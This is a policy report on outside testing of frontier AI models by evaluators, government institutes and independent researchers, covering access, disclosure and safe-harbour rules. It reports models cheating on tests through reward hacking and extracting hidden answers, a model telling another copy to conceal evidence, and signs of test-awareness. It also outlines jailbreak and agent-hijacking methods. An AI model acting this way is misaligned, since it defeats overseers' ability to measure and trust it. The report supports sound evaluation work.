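Practices varied from one model to the next. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing. Later that year, it reported that unnamed evaluators of Grok 4 had been given a helpful-only model for more than five weeks. That would be the longest period any developer reported, but nobody can check it without the evaluators' names or a report. Z.ai said in late 2025 that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to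 a government ministry, had evaluated GLM-4.6 for general safety issues. It said evaluators could publish without its approval, which is nominally more freedom than the American companies allow. Z.ai then commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5.

Google DeepMind reported that outside evaluators, whom it did not name, had up to five weeks to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported a shorter maximum for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta mentioned no outside testing for Llama 4 but reported working with eight outside organisations on Muse Spark, some of which advised on threats and experiments. METR has tested released models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement.

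The table understates outside scrutiny at Anthropic. METR published a partnership evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and it had already reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models were safe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might secretly undermine people's work. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published an assessment of the redactions. Readers don't see the confidential passages, but an outside reviewer can tell them whether the cuts were reasonable.

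METR also published its disagreements with Anthropic. METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found weaknesses in the reasoning and thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could tell it was being tested. The tests had already failed to catch some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for another review, of the company's claims about automated research. Four developers took part in a joint exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR had more access and editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

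### What the findings changed

OpenAI changed the methods of its gpt-oss experiment in response to outside advice. It also took its biology panel's scores into account when it assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for release.

Evaluators that changed a release date are much harder to find. In its 2025 post, OpenAI presents outside assessments as having shaped its decisions to deploy models, but it names no release that an evaluator delayed or stopped. One reason may be that METR didn't call for a delay in its evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those evaluations are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would listen to an evaluator that did.

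An evaluator can also show that a result is misleading. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. METR then had people review the model's apparent successes and found that some came from reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut without doing the intended task. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI used this example in a guide for evaluators, discussed below.

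### When evaluators could not reach a conclusion

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo, which had decided that reaching a judgement would require developing new experiments and take a significant amount of time. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision in the system card. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than the dates suggest.

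METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
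|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, and the highest estimate was far beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

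METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on the general trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test could not establish it.

METR was mildly reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR would worry more if a future model appeared to behave much better, because it might have learned in training to avoid detection. Some of the incidents already involved a model telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that a traditional test before release could not determine whether a model had learned to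 avoid detection, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging was also hard to interpret. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. However, in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Its good behaviour might not carry over to situations it takes to be real.

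### Two proposed standards

The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that evaluators' results were difficult to compare because technical standards were lacking. Two proposals address different parts of this problem. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, covers the minimum conditions under which an evaluator should work, while OpenAI's guide covers how to design a test and report its results.

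AEF-1's guidance is that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system. There were exactly 20 working days between METR's first GPT-5 checkpoint and the day before release, but METR delivered its preliminary results on the 17th working day, and the remaining days were for OpenAI to respond. For Claude Opus 4.6, there were only eight working days between Apollo's first checkpoint and the launch. The guidance might not apply to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR considered a small improvement on GPT-5.

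OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) starts from the fact that a model's performance depends heavily on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. A model may finish a long task with one harness but never with another.

OpenAI recommends choosing the test setup to suit the claim being tested. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest realistic harness and a generous computing budget. Comparing two models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount.

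Evaluators should also report how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks, and contamination, where the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. If a model is still improving when the token budget runs out, OpenAI wants the report to call the score a lower bound. In one British test of cyber skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

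OpenAI asks evaluators measuring its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding software. This is a reasonable minimum, but the developer's software doesn't always get the best performance from a model. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own software. The comparison was imperfect because the tasks differed somewhat, and METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for different kinds of work.

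The playbook sets no minimum testing period and does not cover an evaluator's right to publish or how to handle payment. Its reporting recommendations are subject to security and confidentiality concerns. An evaluator could follow all of it and still need OpenAI's approval to release the report. The playbook also leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, Apollo's main subject.

The two inconclusive evaluations show why evaluators need both kinds of standard. Apollo might have reached a judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 with the 20 working days that AEF-1 suggests. METR's difficulty was deciding how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which more time alone would not have solved. METR followed the practice OpenAI recommends by explaining the problem and publishing the result under each scoring method, so that readers could see how little the headline number meant.

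## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models before release. Developers have given these institutes deeper access than non-profits usually get, so they are the closest existing precedent for other outsiders who want that access. But the arrangements are voluntary, and the institutes work mainly for governments. In 2026, the White House reportedly stopped the American institute from publishing its results and, for a time, asked developers not to share new models with the British one.

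### Voluntary agreements

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Major developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its main concerns include models helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and models acting without human oversight.

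The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, one or two weeks of manual work follow. If the concern remains, the institute moves to several weeks of expert red teaming or experiments comparing people's performance with and without the model. Completing all three tiers would take longer than the two to three weeks OpenAI has typically given its evaluators. The institute called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and thought the science too immature for any outside test to certify a model as safe.

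The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2024, it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after their public release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). NIST planned to work with the British institute on feedback to the companies, and the two institutes later tested a model together before its release. In June 2025, the Trump administration re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

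CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement named Meta.

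An executive order on 2 June 2026 then created a broader system. Developers may give the federal government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The order requires no licence or clearance, and a classified benchmark will determine which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not released the document or said what the tests would measure. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News'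 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The 2025 tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

The best public record of the institutes' access is in two posts from September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The table compares the access Anthropic gave both institutes with the access OpenAI gave the British institute to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

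| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Helpful-only versions | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards | Unreleased prototypes and internal policy on biological misuse | Unreleased prototypes, design details, known weaknesses and detailed content policy |
| Information during tests | Chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse | Scores that the classifiers gave each attempt |
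| Special conditions | Account bans and selected protections switched off | Not specified |
| Contact with staff | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact during critical phases |

Some non-profits have also received helpful-only models and raw chains of thought. Access to the internal details of the safeguards is rarer. These details let a tester look for weak points directly, but they would be less useful for measuring capabilities, which is METR's main work.

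The institutes also had more time. The British team began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, whereas METR had three weeks with GPT-5. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other government agencies can take part. Classified work ordinarily requires security clearances, which would exclude most academics and non-profit staff.

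The British team worked with OpenAI in rounds, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI strengthened its defences in response, and the testers tried again. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some involved errors in the product's configuration that let harmful material pass without triggering the monitoring. OpenAI corrected these, changed how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further.

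By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. The British institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers also had information and freedom from bans that real attackers lack, so a criminal would have found it harder to break through than they did.

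CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. It found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked, but it red-teamed the released version, so customers may already have been exposed to the flaws.

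Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found that hidden instructions and requests disguised in various ways could get past the classifiers. They also built software that improved its own attacks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one attack led it to redesign the underlying safeguards.

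This is better evidence that outside testing changes a product than the evaluations under contract have provided so far. But the companies wrote both accounts and did not say how many weaknesses remained. The institutes confirmed the collaboration in short statements. NIST's statement and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither company mentioned delaying a release because of the findings.

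### Results that stay inside government

Both institutes are publicly funded, but their results may not be published. The British institute says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, and NIST says CAISI's agreements support "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities. Either institute can do this in a confidential briefing. Some of the material also has to stay private, including developers' trade secrets and the details of broken safeguards. The British institute's analysis of how AI might cause harm often depends on highly sensitive information about the people who might use it.

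By the time of its early account, the British institute had published results for four large language models and Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. CAISI has become more secretive. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on models while the administration carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a dispute within the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

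Members of Congress from both parties objected. The *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), dated 26 June, asked the White House about the reported halt. In an accompanying statement, Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that publishing CAISI's research would help American developers of models and benchmarks. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation about its agreements with developers. He also criticised its refusal to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI.

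CAISI was still not publishing its evaluations in November, according to an Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (La Nación). By then, the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hoped the closer ties would bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

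The centre still issues general guidance. In October, it and two other agencies, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the advice drew partly on the centre's experience of testing models. Developers can use such advice, but it doesn't help customers find out whether a particular model is safe.

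The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards. In América TeVé's fuller Spanish version of the story, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating model safety as a national security matter justifies secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An evaluator under contract may need the developer's permission to publish, and a government institute can also be blocked by its own government.

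### Britain loses and regains early access

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The first model was apparently Mythos 5.1. The institute wrote in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had made clear at release that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

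The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

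The British institute had experienced staff, government funding and a record of finding flaws that developers then fixed, but none of this protected its access from a request by another government. A university with a similar voluntary agreement would probably have even less influence.

### Ways in for universities and non-profits

Scale AI's partnership with the American institute looked like the most direct way for an outside organisation to test models with official backing. Announcing it in February 2025, Scale AI said developers of any size could have it run tests designed jointly with the institute, and could choose whether to share the results with the government. The government would not have to build all the testing capacity itself, but developers could still decline to be tested.

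The partnership's first benchmark appeared in October 2026, about 20 months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the partnership was a research agreement, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. The best answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The company declined to discuss its other work with the centre, so it is unclear whether any developer has used the promised route for testing before release.

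NIST also runs a consortium, and members of its group on AI agents commented on the October incident guidance. Commenting gives outside experts some influence over official advice, but it doesn't require access to an unreleased model.

In Britain, researchers can seek funding for independent work through the institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping advanced AI reliable and controllable. OpenAI and Microsoft have backed the project, according to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A grant doesn't oblige any developer to share a model. The institute also needs specialists to write scoring guides, attack models and run experiments with human participants. Academics could do this work under contract or as staff, but they would then have to follow the institute's confidentiality rules. Anyone can use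 Inspect without an agreement, but only on models they already have access to.

### Whether official access displaces independent access

A developer has a limited number of engineers to support outside testers, and may prefer to give its most sensitive material to a government institute with secure facilities. It could then treat the official test as sufficient and turn away universities and non-profits. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no American state could match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI is arguing for a single national system of regulation, but a developer could use the same reasoning to refuse a university access.

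There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to five private or non-profit organisations as well as both institutes, and Anthropic has continued to work with METR. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, raised the opposite concern with the Associated Press. He asked what role remains for government testing if the government encourages the largest developers to evaluate themselves or hire outside firms.

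The events of 2026 are a good reason to keep both government and independent testers. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day Senator Budd wrote to the White House about CAISI's silence. METR had needed OpenAI to review the report but did not need the White House's permission.

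## University and civil-society researchers who have no contract

Most academics and campaign groups have no agreement with any developer, so they can almost never test a model before its release. The developer keeps an unreleased model on its own computers and chooses the few outsiders who may access it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls those invited testers "second-party" evaluators and reserves "third-party" for researchers without a contract. Shayne Longpre of MIT has led much of the effort to get these third-party researchers better protection.

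### Terms of service and closed accounts

To test whether a chatbot will write hate speech or help with a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to, which usually breaks the developer's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaks. The company could close the researcher's account without giving a reason or, in principle, sue.

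"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, but it describes one case. After an artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

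In conversations cited by the paper, researchers said they picked tamer subjects, waited to see what others got away with, and shared sensitive findings only with people they knew. Because these conversations were informal and left out anyone who gave up before starting, they can't show how common the problem was. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The paper's AI examples are mainly account suspensions, while most of the legal threats it cites come from software security and social media.

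### The precedent from software security

Software companies did not always welcome reports of security flaws either. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports from outsiders, worked with the affected companies on fixes and then helped publish the findings. Under the usual rules of vulnerability disclosure, the finder keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. Many companies also pay for reports through schemes called bug bounties.

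Researchers who find flaws could still get into trouble under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which summarises its authors' own proposal, reports that security researchers won an exemption from Section 1201. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Some companies also offer their own safe harbour.

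These protections are for people looking for security flaws. A chatbot giving racist answers is not a security flaw, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that research on AI safety and trustworthiness has no comparable protection. This leaves researchers with some legal risk. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

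### The safe-harbour proposal of March 2024

Longpre and his co-authors proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter. According to ReadWrite, the letter urged AI companies not to repeat the mistakes of social media platforms, many of which had blocked research critical of them.

Under the legal promise, the company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer-crime law, make no claim under the copyright law, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been in good faith. The promise would cover research on any behaviour of the model, including outputs that the usage rules forbid.

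In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and keep details confidential for the agreed period. They might later have to show a court that they had followed these rules. The paper objected to policies at Meta and Anthropic that left the company as the sole judge of good faith, because a company could then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. No company can promise immunity from prosecution, so a researcher who got a model to produce illegal images, for instance, could still be prosecuted.

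Under the technical promise, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith work, because a promise not to sue is little help to a researcher who has lost their account. It would reinstate accounts it had closed by mistake, offer an appeal, and not restrict research merely because the results might be against its interests.

### Who would decide which researchers qualify

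A request for weapon instructions looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. One proposal is for developers to let trusted outside bodies vet researchers. These could be universities, non-profits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme through which companies and government share computing resources with researchers. Each body would approve its own researchers, give them access and take responsibility for any misuse.

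For companies unwilling to give up that much control, the paper describes a system of registration and appeal. Researchers would register their plans with the company in advance. If the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would compare the activity with the registered plan. If they still suspended the account, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within perhaps 30 days.

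Both routes favour people who belong to an institution. The paper complains that access often depends on knowing someone at the company, but its own example criteria include whether the account belongs to a recognised research organisation. An independent artist like the one who tested Midjourney might well not qualify. The paper acknowledges that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. It also acknowledges that it does not fully address the counterarguments, including the risk that the protections would make misuse easier.

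The proposal covers models that are already public. It treats a technical safe harbour as a precondition for wide participation if companies were to offer access before release, but it does not call on them to offer that access.

### How developers have responded

After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the paper described the scope of both phrases as unclear. Other developers were slower. In July 2023, leading companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote that few had done so.

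*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is the best recent comparison. It examines whether an outsider who breaks a model's safeguards has anywhere to report it. This question is narrower than whether the developer promises not to sue, but it is a fair indication of how welcome the research is. Both authors have an interest in the answer, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

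| Developer | Protection for outside researchers, March 2024 | Where to report a jailbreak, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, under NDA |
| Anthropic | Security research only; company judges good faith | Similar bounty under NDA; open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
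| Google | None for research on model behaviour | Feedback forms inside the product |
| Meta | Security research only; company judges good faith | None; jailbreaks excluded |
| Cohere | Stress tests allowed if reported, but no legal promise | Not covered |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Not covered | A general safety email address |

An independent researcher who joins either of the two bounties gives up the freedom to publish, which is the main advantage of having no contract. Participants must apply, and Anthropic forbids them to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is unclear whether participants may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

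Anyone can report to Anthropic's cyber channel without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open with this channel because it was under pressure after the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. They infer this from the timing, but it is plausible because Anthropic kept stricter terms for reports about weapons of mass destruction.

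Researchers who email a company's safety address may not get a substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The paper suggests that fear of liability may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could help someone suing for negligence.

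HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research in January 2026. It protects researchers only where a company adopts it. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and to cover unintended model behaviour as well as security. The European Union's Code of Practice, discussed below, has its own provisions for researchers.

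### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A security researcher can often attack a private copy of a program, but the leading AI models run on their developers' computers, so the researcher needs an account. The 2024 proposal therefore needed a promise about accounts as well as one about lawsuits.

AI flaws are also harder to confirm. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Longpre and Appel want reports to include how often the bad output appears. People may also disagree about whether an output is bad. At a public contest in 2023, one participant got a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the judges disagreed about whether this counted as calling one group of people worth less than another.

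Fixes for jailbreaks are also less certain. Google doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right way to handle them, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of attacks based on a few examples. The British institute's work with OpenAI partly supports their argument, although that work took months.

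Researchers who find a flaw often do not know whom to tell, because a flaw in one model may also affect competing models and every product built on it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told an October 2024 workshop that when he tested ordinary software, there were set rules about whom to notify and when. For AI models, he simply wrote a paper and posted it online, according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker. Researchers also face legal risk. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit a crime merely by keeping or sending the evidence, and a promise from the company cannot remove that risk.

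In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that AI needs its own disclosure process. Their version includes a way to settle disputes over what counts as a flaw, and fuller model cards, which set out what a model is supposed to do. The organisers of the 2024 contest at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried a similar approach. They asked participants for flaws that the model's card had not disclosed, as one winner explained in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The card gives judges a written standard to compare the model with.

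### The 2025 proposal for shared flaw reports

In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors published "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". They again called for safe harbours, and for bounties that cover safety problems as well as security. Their new proposal was a shared system for reporting problems.

A researcher would fill in a standard form identifying the model, the time of the test, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violated. The form would go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who might need to act, including other developers, companies building on the model and government agencies. The public would find out after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long the delay lasted and handle developers' requests for more time.

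In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre describes two ways researchers had been reporting flaws, neither of which ensured a fix. They emailed the developer and might never hear about the flaw again, or they posted it on social media to shame the company.

The reporting form now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the research organisation MITRE's had 53. Google's security programme accepted reports of three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A researcher whose attack worked on several models had to fill in a different form for each.

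The flaw-reporting tool FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to about 30. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs anyone who answers yes to the last question to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. For other flaws, it produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it, but the researcher decides whether to send it.

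*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the tool at its launch in July 2026 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Several developers advised on the design, but nothing obliges them to accept a report, reply to it or fix the flaw. The team has tested the form with security researchers but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the organisations it consulted were North American or European. The tool is for flaws in AI systems already in use, so it doesn't give anyone earlier access to a model.

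### Public red teaming at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked chatbots over two and a half days at DEF CON. Nine companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number, invent a law or stereotype a group of people. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives the organisers' count of 17,469 conversations, averaging about nine messages each.

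The organisers published their results in April 2024. Participants succeeded most often with faulty mathematics, where judges accepted 76% of submissions, followed by geographical misinformation (61%) and legal misinformation (45%), ITPro Today reported. These figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause failures and submitted only the attempts they thought had worked.

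According to the report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most effective methods looked much like normal use. People asked for a story, set up a role play or claimed to be an authority on the subject. The organisers concluded that users might mislead a model by accident, by showing which answer they expected.

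The companies accepted this scrutiny only after the White House became involved, and on restrictive conditions. Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the published conversations do not identify the companies, so readers cannot use them to tell whose model was safest. Comparison would have been difficult anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied a complete product with filters. Cohere and Google staff co-wrote the report, and the corporate, government and civil-society partners reviewed it before publication.

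The contest mainly tested models already on the market, though the research models may have given some participants access that ordinary customers lacked. Its short conversations were better suited to testing for bias and misinformation than to testing the hours-long autonomous tasks that METR studies. It brought in people whom developers rarely recruit, including 220 community college students, but they had to get to Las Vegas. A doctoral student who tried the same prompts in English and German found the models more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German.

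Singapore's government organised a contest in late 2024 to address that gap, again with Humane Intelligence. Participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages, and more than 300 others joined online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. The models included versions of Claude and Llama that were already public. In a smaller contest in 2026, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak data.

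### Access programmes, invited networks and open models

Some developers offer academics free credits or more detailed access through researcher access programmes. In March 2024, OpenAI's programme offered subsidised credits, and Anthropic had a limited one for early access. These programmes mostly covered released models. Credits help university groups that can't afford thousands of queries, but the company still chooses who gets them. Rejected applicants often received no reply, and Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped.

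Joining a developer's own network of testers is the most direct way for an individual academic to get access to an unreleased model. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the October 2024 workshop that the company used its Red Teaming Network to discover new risks and stress-test its systems. OpenAI selects members from those who apply, and they work on its terms. OpenAI acknowledged a Western and academic bias in its choice of experts for GPT-4, so a campaign group concerned with welfare claimants or speakers of a minority language, for example, would have been less likely to be invited.

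Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give researchers the most freedom. A university gets white-box access on its own computers, and the developer can't end that access by closing an account. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent research concentrated on Meta's Llama models for this reason. However, the Llama 2 licence allowed Meta to withdraw permission if someone used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Researchers also need suitable computers, which many smaller groups lack.

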